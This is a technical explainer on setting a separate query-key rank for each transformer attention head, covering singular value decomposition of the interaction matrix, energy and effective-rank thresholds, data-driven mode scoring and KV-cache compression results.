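# Choosing a separate query-key rank for each attention head in a transformer

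## What the query-key rank of a head is

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors in each layer. Within a layer, the feed-forward part processes each token separately, and the attention part moves information between tokens. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel. For every token, each head computes how much to draw on each of the other tokens and what to take from them.

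An attention head compares tokens in a space with far fewer dimensions than the token vectors. Its query-key rank is roughly the number of independent comparisons that go into each score. Most models give every head the same maximum rank. Several lines of work now choose the rank separately for each head, to save memory or computation or to make heads easier to interpret, but they don't all use "rank" in the same sense. The word has at least five meanings, and a result about one often has little bearing on the others.

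### From queries and keys to one matrix

An attention head scores a pair of tokens, a and b, using their vectors x_a and x_b, which have length d. It multiplies x_a by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and x_b by another learned matrix W_K to get a key. Both have length d_h, the head dimension. Their dot product, divided by √d_h, is the score of token b for token a. Softmax exponentiates each of token a's scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head also multiplies every token's vector by a matrix W_V to get a value vector. It then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, and an output matrix maps this sum back to length d.

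This recipe comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Their base model had token vectors of length 512 and eight heads of dimension 64. They divided the scores by √d_h because the dot product of two vectors with independent entries of variance 1 has variance d_h, and very large scores make the gradient of softmax almost zero. Head dimensions of 64 and 128 remain common.

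Where the head looks depends only on W_Q and W_K, and what it fetches depends on W_V and the output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed the two halves separately, which is why one can speak of a query-key rank and leave the values out of it. Writing out the dot product then shows that W_Q and W_K only ever act as a pair:

q_a · k_b = (x_a W_Q)(x_b W_K)^T = x_a (W_Q W_K^T) x_b^T = x_a M_h x_b^T

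The head's interaction matrix is M_h = W_Q W_K^T. It has d rows and d columns, but its rank, the number of independent directions among its outputs, cannot exceed d_h. This is because W_Q reduces any input vector to d_h numbers, and W_K^T then uses those numbers as weights to combine d_h fixed directions. In the 2017 model, M_h has 262,144 entries and a rank of at most 64. M_h is useful for analysis, but nobody multiplies it out to run a model because, as McCormick notes in *Reframing Attention*, that would take more computation than keeping the two smaller matrices separate.

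M_h is more useful to study than W_Q or W_K alone, which are partly arbitrary. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, point out that if R is a rotation, W_Q R and W_K R give the same product as W_Q and W_K. Two heads can therefore have identical scores even though their weights look unrelated. They also show that when an implementation adds bias vectors to queries and keys, the key bias shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels. The query bias adds a term that depends only on the key token, so in these models M_h gives only the part of the score that depends on both tokens.

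### Singular modes and the best approximation

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For M_h it supplies singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, at most d_h of them above zero, along with a set of perpendicular unit vectors u_i on the query side and another set v_i on the key side. Put into the score, before the division by √d_h, this gives

x_a M_h x_b^T = σ_1 (x_a · u_1)(x_b · v_1) + σ_2 (x_a · u_2)(x_b · v_2) + …

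Each term, called a singular mode, is the product of σ_i, token a's component along the query direction u_i, and token b's component along the matching key direction v_i. Suppose u_1 picked out verbs and v_1 picked out nouns that can serve as subjects. Mode 1 would then raise the score when token a is a verb and token b is such a noun, by an amount proportional to σ_1.

*Attend at the Right Resolution* (Raza, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) assigns a factor of √σ_i to each side, so the score is exactly the dot product of a query-side vector and a key-side vector, each with one coordinate per mode. Lowering the rank means dropping coordinates. Keeping r_h of them gives the head a new W_Q and a new W_K, each with r_h columns instead of d_h.

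If we keep the r largest singular values and drop the rest, no other matrix of rank r or less is closer to the original. This is the Eckart-Young theorem. The squared error, summed over all entries, equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. With singular values 4, 2 and 1, the best rank-2 approximation has a squared error of 1 out of a total of 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) trace the result to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936, with Mirsky's extension in 1960 to every measure of matrix size that rotations leave unchanged.

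The theorem is about the entries of M_h, but a head's behaviour also depends on its input tokens, so the best approximation to the matrix need not be the best approximation to the attention. *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example. If all tokens have nearly the same component along some mode's directions, that mode adds nearly the same constant to every score, and softmax removes it, however large the singular value. Exact rank is also a poor way to tell trained heads apart, since small singular values are rarely exactly zero. In practice, a "low-rank head" is one whose later modes are small by some measure, such as a share of spectral energy or an effective rank.

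Most recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call a core component of modern transformers. RoPE rotates each query and key, within a set of two-dimensional planes, by angles that depend on the token's position. The rotations preserve the vectors' lengths. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. A head therefore has a separate interaction matrix, W_Q R_D W_K^T, for each distance D, and M_h is the matrix at distance zero. Sanyal and colleagues show that each of these matrices has rank at most d_h, but the modes generally differ from one distance to another, so the SVD of M_h is only a proxy for the modes at other distances.

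### Four other quantities that share the name

The rank of the key projection matters most to people who want to save memory. A language model generates text one token at a time, and at every step each head needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The model stores them in the KV cache and rereads them instead of recomputing them. *PuzzleKV* (2026) describes how every new token adds another key-value pair to the cache.

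Cache compression methods often modify W_K without using W_Q. *STAR-KV* (Bhatnagar, Moradifirouzabadi and colleagues, 2026) factors W_K into two thin matrices and stores the intermediate vector, of length r, instead of the full key. *Don't be so Stief!* (2026) projects the keys onto r directions, and cites an earlier method, EigenAttention, for the observation that this projects the queries too. If the columns of P are the r directions, then q · (P P^T k) = (P^T q) · (P^T k), so the part of the query outside the span of those columns no longer affects the attention score. Reducing the keys to rank r therefore also limits M_h to rank at most r.

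Truncating W_K can still keep a different direction from truncating M_h to the same rank. Suppose a head has d_h = 2, its W_K has singular values 10 and 1, and its W_Q scales the two matching coordinates by 0.01 and 5. The modes of M_h then have strengths 0.1 and 5. Truncating W_K to rank 1 keeps the direction with singular value 10, so the head's only remaining mode has strength 0.1. Truncating M_h to rank 1 keeps the mode of strength 5. A key direction can therefore be large in the weights but barely affect the scores, because the queries have only small components along it.

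Grouped-query attention (GQA; Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) divides the query heads into groups and gives each group a single key head and a single value head, which makes the cache smaller. Each query head still has its own M_h, but all the heads in a group share one W_K, so shortening the stored key lowers the maximum rank of M_h for every head in the group.

Fine-tuning involves a different rank, that of the change to the weights. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), the trainer freezes a pretrained matrix W_0 and learns an addition BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The update then has rank at most r, and the trainer adjusts far fewer numbers. On the language model GPT-3, an r of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. These values of r describe only the change the weights needed for a new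 task. The frozen matrix typically has full rank, and its sum with BA generally does too.

The rank of a LoRA update is a poor guide to the rank of M_h. For example, let d = 3 and d_h = 2, and let W_Q and W_K both have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). M_h is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. Its rank is 2, the maximum for this head dimension, which is what "full rank" means for a head. If we attach LoRA to W_Q, B starts at zero, so the update has rank 0 while M_h still has rank 2. If training then produces an update with first row (−1, 0) and zeros elsewhere, the update's rank rises to 1 and the rank of M_h falls to 1.

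LoRA's r is also not a per-head rank. Hu and colleagues treat the query projection of a whole layer as one matrix, although the model slices its output into heads. When a rank-8 update is sliced the same way, each head gets an update of rank up to 8, and all these updates depend on the same eight input directions. *AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assigns different ranks to different weight matrices, but not to individual heads, and its updates also start at zero. A high AdaLoRA rank on a query matrix means that fine-tuning changed that matrix substantially, but it does not show which heads changed or how many modes any head had before fine-tuning.

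A designer chooses a head's width, d_h, before training, usually by dividing d by the number of heads. Cordonnier and colleagues call the common choice of 64 arbitrary. The rank of M_h cannot exceed d_h, but a trained head may rely on far fewer modes than its width permits. Truncating a 64-wide head to 16 modes gives it the same maximum rank as a head trained with width 16, but in the second case the rest of the network learns to work within that limit during training. Truncation can also only remove modes, while a designer can make a head wider than usual.

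The remaining quantity is the rank of the attention pattern, the n-by-n table of weights a head produces on n tokens. The raw scores form the table X M_h X^T, where the rows of X are the token vectors, so the rank of that table is at most d_h. Softmax can raise the rank above d_h. Suppose a head with d_h = 2 places n tokens at different points on a circle, with each token's query pointing the same way as its own key. Each token scores itself highest, and if the circle is large enough, nearly all of each token's weight falls on itself. The pattern is then close to the identity matrix, which has rank n, although M_h has rank 2. The pattern can also be close to a matrix of much lower rank than M_h. If M_h has 64 equal but tiny singular values, the weights are nearly uniform, and a uniform pattern has rank 1.

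So d_h does not cap the rank of the pattern, but it does restrict which patterns are possible. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) consider the case where token vectors, queries and keys all have length d. If d is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent, some choice of W_Q and W_K produces any given pattern of positive weights. If d is smaller than n, some patterns are impossible. Their counterexample has two tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights, so its attention always splits evenly and can never be 0.75 and 0.25. More generally, without a mask, the logarithm of each attention weight equals its scaled score minus a constant for its row, so the matrix of logarithms has rank at most d_h + 1.

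### Why unequal ranks, and what one has to decide

The most pressing reason to lower query-key ranks is to save memory. With four sequences at the full 128K-token context, Bhatnagar and colleagues put the KV cache at 81% of the 85 GB that LLaMA-3.1-8B takes up. Reading the cache also takes time. When Ainslie and colleagues converted a large T5 model to eight shared key-value heads, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average quality score fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. However, a lower query-key rank shrinks only the cached keys, so if keys and values start out equally long, cutting the keys to a quarter of their length shrinks the cache by three eighths.

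Saving computation is a weaker reason to reduce a head's rank. Keeping r_h of d_h modes multiplies the computation for the query and key projections, and for the scores, by r_h/d_h. But in an encoder layer of the 2017 transformer, the query and key matrices hold only a sixth of the weights, so halving every head's rank removes a twelfth of the layer's weights. The scores take up a larger share of the computation in long texts, since their number grows with the square of the length.

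A low rank could also help people who study what heads do, because a head with three modes has only three pairs of directions to interpret, while a full head has 64 or 128. The undivided matrix can be hard to interpret. McCormick passed the word "happy" through the M_h of one head in BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked for the vocabulary entries nearest to the result. They were "make", "making", "made", "makes" and "people", which are readable but don't explain much. Even with few modes, the algebra doesn't guarantee that each one has a plain meaning.

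The argument for unequal ranks is that heads differ in how quickly their singular values fall off. Suppose one head has singular values 4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, another has 2, 2, 2 and 2, and there is room to keep four modes in total. Keeping two modes from each head leaves out squared singular values that sum to 8.02. Keeping one from the first head and three from the second uses the same storage but leaves out only 4.03. Experiments are needed to find out how much halving this matrix error improves the model.

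Someone who wants to try this on a real model faces these choices, roughly in this order:

1. Which rank to cut, and for what purpose. Saving cache memory calls for shorter stored keys, while a study of what heads do calls for M_h. The cut need not be permanent either: Raza and colleagues use a low-rank version of each head only to find promising stretches of text, then compute exact attention there with the full keys, so the full cache stays in memory.
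2. How to judge a mode. Singular values come free with the weights. Adding data means running a calibration set, a small sample of inputs, through the model.
3. Whether each head gets its rank from its own threshold, or all heads compete for a fixed total.
4. Whether to compute the ranks once from finished weights, learn them in further training, or fix unequal widths before training begins.
5. How to run the result. Sanyal and colleagues warn that padding the short queries and keys back to their old length erases the saving.
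6. What to compare it with. The natural yardstick is a uniform baseline, the same total rank in equal shares, because a comparison with the uncut model cannot show whether the unequal division helped.

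## Setting each head's rank from its singular values

The least compute-intensive way to set a head's rank needs only the trained weights. The method is to compute the singular values of M_h and keep the fewest modes that preserve a chosen amount of the matrix.

### Energy thresholds

In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) compute the singular values of M_h from a smaller matrix, (W_Q^T W_Q)(W_K^T W_K), which has d_h rows and columns. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of M_h. For a head of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584 and d_h is 128, this takes tens of millions of operations instead of the tens of billions needed to use M_h directly.

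Truncating the head also requires the singular vectors, which can be computed quickly too by using a QR factorisation. We can write W_Q = Q_1 R_1 and W_K = Q_2 R_2, where Q_1 and Q_2 have perpendicular columns of length 1, and R_1 and R_2 are d_h by d_h. Then M_h = Q_1 (R_1 R_2^T) Q_2^T. The small matrix R_1 R_2^T has the same nonzero singular values as M_h, and multiplying its left singular vectors by Q_1 and its right singular vectors by Q_2 gives those of M_h.

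The next step is to turn the singular values into energy shares. Mode i has the share

p_i = σ_i² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

and the head's rank r_h is the smallest r for which p_1 + … + p_r reaches a chosen threshold. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, measure heads with exactly this rule. By the Eckart-Young theorem, a 95% threshold limits the squared error in M_h to 5% of the sum of its squared entries.

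Suppose one head of dimension 4 has singular values 8, 2, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 4, 4 and 4. The first head's squared singular values are 64, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 70. Its largest mode accounts for 91.4% of the energy and its largest two for 97.1%, so a 95% threshold gives rank 2. In the second head each mode accounts for 25%, so the same threshold gives rank 4.

Some authors sum the singular values without squaring them. The first head's running totals are then 66.7%, 83.3%, 91.7% and 100%, so a 95% threshold keeps all four modes and gives the two heads the same rank. Squaring gives large values more weight, so a threshold on squares never keeps more modes than the same threshold on the plain values, and often keeps far fewer. Thresholds from two papers are comparable only if both papers square the values or neither does.

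*AttSVD* (2026) finds a rank for each head by applying a squared-energy threshold to the cached keys and values instead of the weights. Its cache allows only one rank per matrix, so it then takes the maximum, the mean or a percentile of the heads' ranks. For the two example heads, the maximum is 4, which saves nothing. The mean is 3, which preserves 75% of the second head's energy.

In real models, the rank depends heavily on the threshold. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) computes the singular values of M_h for every head in five language models. The table gives the number of modes the median head needs at four thresholds on squared energy.

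| Model | d_h | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 40 | 49 | 55 | 61 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 29 | 38 | 44 | 54 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 57 | 75 | 88 | 107 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 53 | 70 | 83 | 104 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 50 | 66 | 80 | 102 |

Lee overstates how flat these spectra are. If all singular values were equal, a 90% threshold would keep 58 of 64 modes, or 116 of 128. The median head keeps between 52% and 77% of its modes at that threshold, so the possible savings are still modest.

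Qasim and colleagues got much lower figures with the same rule. At 90%, the mean rank was 21.2 out of 64 in SmolLM2-135M, 20.0 out of 64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70.2 out of 256 in Gemma 3 4B, or 27% to 33% of the head dimension. The two papers have no model in common, so differences between the models may explain the gap. Either way, a rank measured on one model is a poor estimate for another.

Averages also don't show the differences between heads. Qasim and colleagues found a few extreme cases in Gemma, where 3 of 136 heads needed ten modes or fewer and one head in the first layer needed only one.

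### Effective rank and the HASA rule

An energy threshold depends on a number that someone has to pick. Effective rank doesn't. It treats the energy shares as probabilities and measures how evenly they are spread, using the entropy

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

with natural logarithms. The effective rank is e^H. If k modes have equal shares and the rest have none, it is exactly k. For the two example heads it is 1.44 and 4.

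Effective rank also depends on whether the singular values are squared. Yang and colleagues compute the shares from unsquared values, which raises the first head's effective rank from 1.44 to 2.67. This choice can reverse the order of two heads. A head with singular values 8, 4, 0 and 0 has an effective rank of 1.65 with squaring, which is higher than the first head's, and 1.89 without it, which is lower.

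Raza and colleagues combine effective rank with an energy threshold in HASA (Head-Adaptive Sparse Attention), a method for speeding up attention over long texts. They use squared shares and compute two ranks for each head. One is the effective rank, rounded up. The other is the smallest rank at which the dropped modes hold no more than a set share of the energy, 10% by default. The head gets the larger of the two:

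r_h = max(⌈e^H⌉, smallest r with p_{r+1} + p_{r+2} + … ≤ 0.10)

In the first example head, one mode leaves out only 8.6% of the energy, so rank 1 meets the residual limit. But the effective rank of 1.44 rounds up to 2, so the head gets 2 modes. The second head gets 4 modes by either measure.

Using effective rank alone can discard too much energy. Suppose one mode of a 64-wide head holds 80% of the energy and the other 63 share the remaining 20% equally. The effective rank is 3.8, but keeping four modes would discard 19% of the energy. The residual limit raises the rank to 33. When all 64 modes are equal, the effective rank is 64, while the residual limit alone would require only 58.

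Raza and colleagues compute M_h without the RoPE rotations, although both models they test use RoPE. The omission probably matters little for comparing heads. Yang and colleagues recomputed their effective ranks with the rotations included, averaging over distances of up to 128K tokens, and the order of the heads within each layer hardly changed (the mean rank correlation was at least 0.984 in three models).

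### How much the per-head ranks helped in HASA

HASA uses the truncated heads only to choose which tokens get exact attention. It divides the text into blocks of eight tokens and represents each token by a short key vector of length r_h. It then merges neighbouring blocks whose key vectors point in similar directions, up to 512 tokens per block. It summarises each block by its average key vector and a measure of spread, and the head scores these summaries against a shortened query to pick the best blocks.

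HASA is an easy test of the rank rule. It computes attention to the chosen tokens exactly, so dropping a mode does harm only if it changes which blocks the head selects.

Raza and colleagues tested HASA on two open-weight models, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. One benchmark was RULER-32K, a set of synthetic retrieval and question-answering tasks on 32K-token texts. When each query could attend to 1,024 tokens, Ministral averaged 92.21% with HASA, compared with 93.15% with full attention and 91.97% with UNIQUE, the strongest rival method. Qwen3 scored 86.79% with HASA, 91.93% with full attention and 86.01% with UNIQUE. These comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the ranks.

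The paper's ablation, run at the same 1,024-token budget, switches HASA's adaptive ranks and adaptive block sizes on and off. The fixed-rank versions give every head the average of HASA's ranks, which makes them a proper uniform baseline. Fixed blocks are eight tokens long.

| Rank | Blocks | Accuracy | Normalised recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 91.18% | 91.6% |
| Per head | Fixed | 91.42% | 93.4% |
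| Fixed | Merged | 91.50% | 94.0% |
| Per head | Merged | 92.21% | 100% |

Recall is the share of full attention's weight that falls on the selected tokens, normalised so that complete HASA scores 100%. Per-head ranks add 0.24 points of accuracy and 1.8 points of normalised recall with fixed blocks, and 0.71 and 6.0 points with merged blocks. The larger gain with merged blocks makes sense because HASA also uses the short key vectors to decide which blocks to merge. But the results come from one benchmark, with a single score per setting and no error bars, so the 0.24-point difference could easily be noise.

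The paper also reports that HASA captures 88.1% of full attention's weight, while a fixed configuration captures 80.7%. That configuration has both a shared rank and fixed blocks, so the 7.4-point gap measures the two changes together. The normalised figures appear to be recall divided by 88.1%. If so, per-head ranks alone would raise recall from 80.7% to about 82.3%, and merging alone would raise it to about 82.8%. The other half of the gap, about 3.7 points, appears only when both changes are made.

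How high the ranks are overall seems to matter at least as much as how they are divided among the heads. Accuracy was 92.21% with a residual limit of either 5% or 10%, but fell to 91.98% at 15% and 91.04% at 20%. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% lowered accuracy by 1.17 points, which is more than per-head ranks raised it in either row of the ablation.

### What the weights leave out

An energy threshold doesn't account for how large real inputs are along each direction. Suppose tokens typically have components of size 0.1 along both directions of the first example head's top mode, and 3 along both directions of its third mode. The top mode contributes 8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08 to a typical score, and the third contributes 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. A 95% threshold still keeps the top mode and drops the third.

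Lee's measurements show that a head's scores on a passage can need far fewer components than its weights do. Besides decomposing M_h, Lee ran 256-token passages from five books through the same models and decomposed each head's table of scores, after subtracting each row's average because it does not affect the softmax output. In the median head, 2 to 11 components accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, while the same share of M_h took 38 to 75 modes. An energy threshold therefore keeps many modes that matter little to any one passage.

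Lee's experiment measured how many directions each passage uses, but different passages could still share many of those directions. It therefore doesn't establish Lee's conclusion that the useful directions change with every text, so that no fixed projection can compress the keys well. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) pooled keys from a mixed set of benchmark questions and found that, after subtracting the average key, each head's keys still varied mainly along a few directions. A projection chosen once from sample data might therefore work. Sanyal and colleagues also use a threshold, but they apply it to the modes' importance scores instead of their energy.

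Even an approximation that keeps most of the energy of the actual scores can change attention substantially, because softmax exponentiates the errors. Lee kept only the ten largest components of each score table, which preserved at least 90% of the variation in the median head. The absolute changes in a token's attention weights still summed to between 0.31 and 0.46 on average, so roughly 15% to 23% of its attention moved to other tokens.

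Energy shares also don't reflect the size of a head's scores. If we divide all the singular values of the first example head by 100, its shares and rank stay the same, but its scores become so small that its attention may be almost uniform. An absolute cut-off takes size into account. *CLOVER* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for decomposing M_h head by head and describes removing every singular value below a chosen threshold. A cut-off of 1.5 would keep two modes of the original head and none of the shrunken one.

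Neither kind of threshold accounts for how much the model relies on the head. Yang and colleagues restricted half the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens, and tested the model on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. The unrestricted model scored 48.65 on average. The restricted model scored 47.55 when the heads with low effective rank could still attend to the full text, 30.89 when the heads were chosen at random, and 23.31 when the heads with high effective rank could still attend to it.

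So the heads that would get the fewest modes were the ones whose restriction hurt the model most. This shows that a low rank doesn't mean a head is unimportant, though the experiment removed tokens rather than modes, so it doesn't show that cutting the rank of these heads would do the same damage. An energy threshold allows every head the same relative error, regardless of how much that error harms the model.

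The result also depends on how the spectrum is summarised. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares), the score dropped to 32.46, barely better than chance. They didn't test the squared effective rank that HASA uses.

### Whether small singular values matter

Every rule in this section discards the smallest singular values first, and there is good evidence that the largest ones matter most. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted the top 1% of singular directions in selected layers of four models, or two of the 128 directions in a head. The models kept only 42% to 89% of their scores on reasoning benchmarks. These losses overstate the effect of removing two query-key directions from a typical head, because the deletion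 also covered the value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers, and the selection favoured layers with unusually concentrated spectra.

The small values still affect the model's predictions, though. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each weight matrix in the language model Pythia into ten equal groups, deleted one group at a time, and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the query and key matrices, deleting the largest values had the most effect. The effect shrank for groups of smaller values, but they still contributed. In some feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting a group from the middle.

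Staats and colleagues deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values from nearly all of BERT's matrices. When they did this before fine-tuning the model on yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but accuracy fell sharply when they did it after fine-tuning. This is a reason to set ranks before fine-tuning, or at least to test again after it. The evidence is indirect for M_h, because they truncated whole weight matrices rather than M_h itself, and a small singular value of W_K can belong to a strong mode of M_h.

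Meng and colleagues test the rule more directly. They decomposed the heads of GPT-2 XL, which doesn't use RoPE, and removed the same fraction of modes from every layer, smallest first. Perplexity rose from 14.78 to 15.89 with an eighth of the modes removed, 17.45 with a quarter removed and 35.12 with half removed. Removing an eighth of the original query and key coordinates, without the SVD, raised it to 33.76. So singular values are a far better guide to what can be removed than the raw coordinates, but removing even the smallest eighth of the modes has some effect.

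In Lee's table, the median head of the smallest GPT-2 needs 49 of its 64 modes to keep 90% of the energy, so a 90% threshold would remove about a quarter of them. If the heads of GPT-2 XL are similar, these results suggest that permanently removing that share would raise perplexity by about 18%, to around 17.45. Some of that increase may come from the value and output matrices, which Meng and colleagues decompose in the same way. Further training reversed much of the damage, bringing the model with half its modes removed back to a perplexity of 17.22 after 66 million tokens.

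Qasim and colleagues report a much worse outcome. They cut the key and value projections of two small models from rank 64 to rank 32, which they say preserves over 95% of the spectral energy, but at most 15% of the generated tokens still matched the original model's. Token matching is a harsh test because one changed word can alter everything after it, but the models' predicted probabilities had also moved very far from the originals. Preserving most of the spectral energy therefore doesn't guarantee a working model. The experiment can't show how per-head query-key ranks would have done, because it gave every head the same rank and also shortened the values.

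## Using sample data to decide which modes a head needs

A mode's singular value measures how strongly a head would respond to inputs along that mode's pair of directions, but real inputs may hardly ever lie along them. To check, one can run a calibration set of text or images through the model and record the token vectors that reach each head. Sanyal and colleagues use these vectors to score each mode. They call the method SVD-Attention and present it as a tool more for analysing models than for compressing them.

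### How SVD-Attention scores a mode

The method treats each head separately:

1. Compute the SVD of M_h, which gives the singular values σ_i and the directions u_i and v_i.
2. For every token vector x in the calibration set, compute x · u_i and x · v_i, its components on the query side and the key side of mode i.
3. Within each calibration example, compute the variance of each component across tokens. Average over the examples to get A_i for the query side and B_i for the key side.
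4. Give the mode the score I_i = σ_i √(A_i B_i).
5. Sort the modes by score and keep the fewest whose scores add up to at least 1 − ε of the head's total.
6. Build a new W_Q and W_K from the directions of the r_h retained modes, scaling each column by √σ_i.

The square root in step 4 is the geometric mean of the two variances. It equals the product of the two standard deviations, so I_i roughly measures how much the mode makes scores vary between token pairs. Step 5 adds up the scores without squaring them.

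Suppose a head has three modes, and that each component marked ± is positive for half the tokens and negative for the other half:

| Mode | σ_i | Query component | Key component | A_i | B_i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | ±1 | always 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | ±1 | ±1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | ±3 | ±2 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

With ε = 0.1, SVD-Attention keeps modes 2 and 3. A 90% threshold on squared singular values would keep modes 1 and 2, which hold 99% of the energy, and drop mode 3.

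Dropping mode 1 is correct here. If a token has a query component of +1, mode 1 adds 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 to its score for every key. Ignoring the division by √d_h, which doesn't affect the argument, the token's weight on key j is

e^(s_j + 20) / (e^(s_1 + 20) + e^(s_2 + 20) + …) = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

where s_j is the score from the other two modes. The factor e^20 cancels, so mode 1 has no effect on attention despite having the largest singular value. *WildCat* (2026) gives the general version of this proof: subtracting the same vector from every key leaves softmax attention unchanged. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, confirm in experiments on several language tasks that models can do without a key bias, which cancels in the same way.

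### When the queries are constant instead

If the two sides of mode 1 are swapped, every token has a query component of 2 and the key components are ±1. The mode then adds 20 to the score of every key with a positive component and subtracts 20 from the rest. Modes 2 and 3 together can change a score by at most 10, so every token gives almost all its attention to the keys with positive mode 1 components. But the query-side variance is zero, so mode 1's score is also zero, and SVD-Attention drops the mode that determines which keys receive attention.

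This is a consequence of the formula, not an experimental finding. To see where it comes from, write the query component as its mean p plus a deviation δp, and the key component as its mean k plus a deviation δk. The mode's contribution is then

σ(p + δp)(k + δk) = σpk + σk·δp + σp·δk + σ·δp·δk

The first two terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. The third is a preference, shared by all queries, for certain keys, and the fourth depends on both tokens. SVD-Attention's score measures the size of the fourth term and ignores the third. Sanyal and colleagues argue that some large modes can be discarded because they add only a near-constant offset. This is true when the keys are constant, but not when only the queries are.

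Other work confirms that queries and keys aren't interchangeable. *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) points out that adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the result, while shifting a query generally does. Luo and colleagues show that adding a vector to every query leaves the result unchanged if and only if that vector has the same dot product with every key.

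One possible fix is to replace the query component's variance with its mean square, which includes the mean. A mode with constant keys would still score zero, while the swapped mode 1 would score 10 × 2 × 1 = 20. *SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) uses this combination of uncentred queries and centred keys to compress keys.

The heads most at risk are those that attend to the same kind of token whatever the query, such as punctuation or the first token of the text. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, found many such heads in vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches. They gave each head a learned bias that depends only on the key token and compared it with the average query-key score each key received. The correlation between the two rose from about 0.5 in early layers to about 0.98 in the last ones. In the final layers, choosing one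 set of keys for all queries worked almost as well as choosing a separate set for each query.

Nearly constant queries seem to be common in language models too. *TriAttention* (2026) divides the length of a head's average query by the average length of its queries, which gives 1 if all the queries point the same way. Before RoPE is applied, this ratio is close to 1 in the vast majority of Qwen3-8B's heads. The ignored term is therefore often large, although the query components of some modes may still vary.

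With RoPE, even a mode with constant keys can matter, because the rotation makes the keys differ by position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes heads that attend to tokens at particular distances, producing diagonal lines in a table of attention weights. Before rotation, the queries in these heads are nearly the same for all tokens, and so are the keys. RoPE creates the pattern. Both variances would be small in such a head, so the score could rank the modes that contribute to the pattern near the bottom. However, Sanyal and colleagues argue that their selection of modes doesn't depend on position.

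### What the data adds to the singular values

Using data helped most in a test of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on NewsQA. In this task, the model answers questions by marking a span of a news article, and F1 measures how well that span overlaps with the correct one, out of 100. Sanyal and colleagues truncated every head in layers 4 to 7 (of 12, counting from 0) with ε = 0.3. F1 was 59.77 with their score and 20.73 when they ranked modes by singular value alone, even though ranking by singular value kept about ten more modes per head.

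The untruncated model scored 70.81, so even the better ranking lost 11 points. The paper classes these layers as critical, and nobody would choose to truncate them this heavily. On the image classifier ViT-B, with layers 6 to 8 truncated, using sample data improved accuracy by only 0.10 points at ε = 0.1, 0.49 at ε = 0.2 and 0.74 at ε = 0.3.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the RoBERTa result to large modes that only add a near-constant offset. Such offsets looked less important in an older measurement of similar models.

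*Eigen Analysis of Self-Attention and its Reconstruction from Partial Computation* (2021) found that in BERT-base, each token's average score, the part softmax cancels, accounts for a negligible share of the variation in scores. A simpler explanation is that the variance is low wherever tokens have only small components along a mode, and ranking by singular value keeps those modes too. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

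SVD-Attention can remove many modes from layers that tolerate truncation, which the paper calls "flagged". In RoBERTa, these are layers 8 to 11. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the unmodified model had an F1 of 83.01. With ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average head in the flagged layers kept 49, 38 and 29 of its 64 modes, and F1 was 83.24, 83.09 and 82.85. The largest loss was 0.16 points, at ε = 0.3, where the average flagged-layer head lost more than half its modes.

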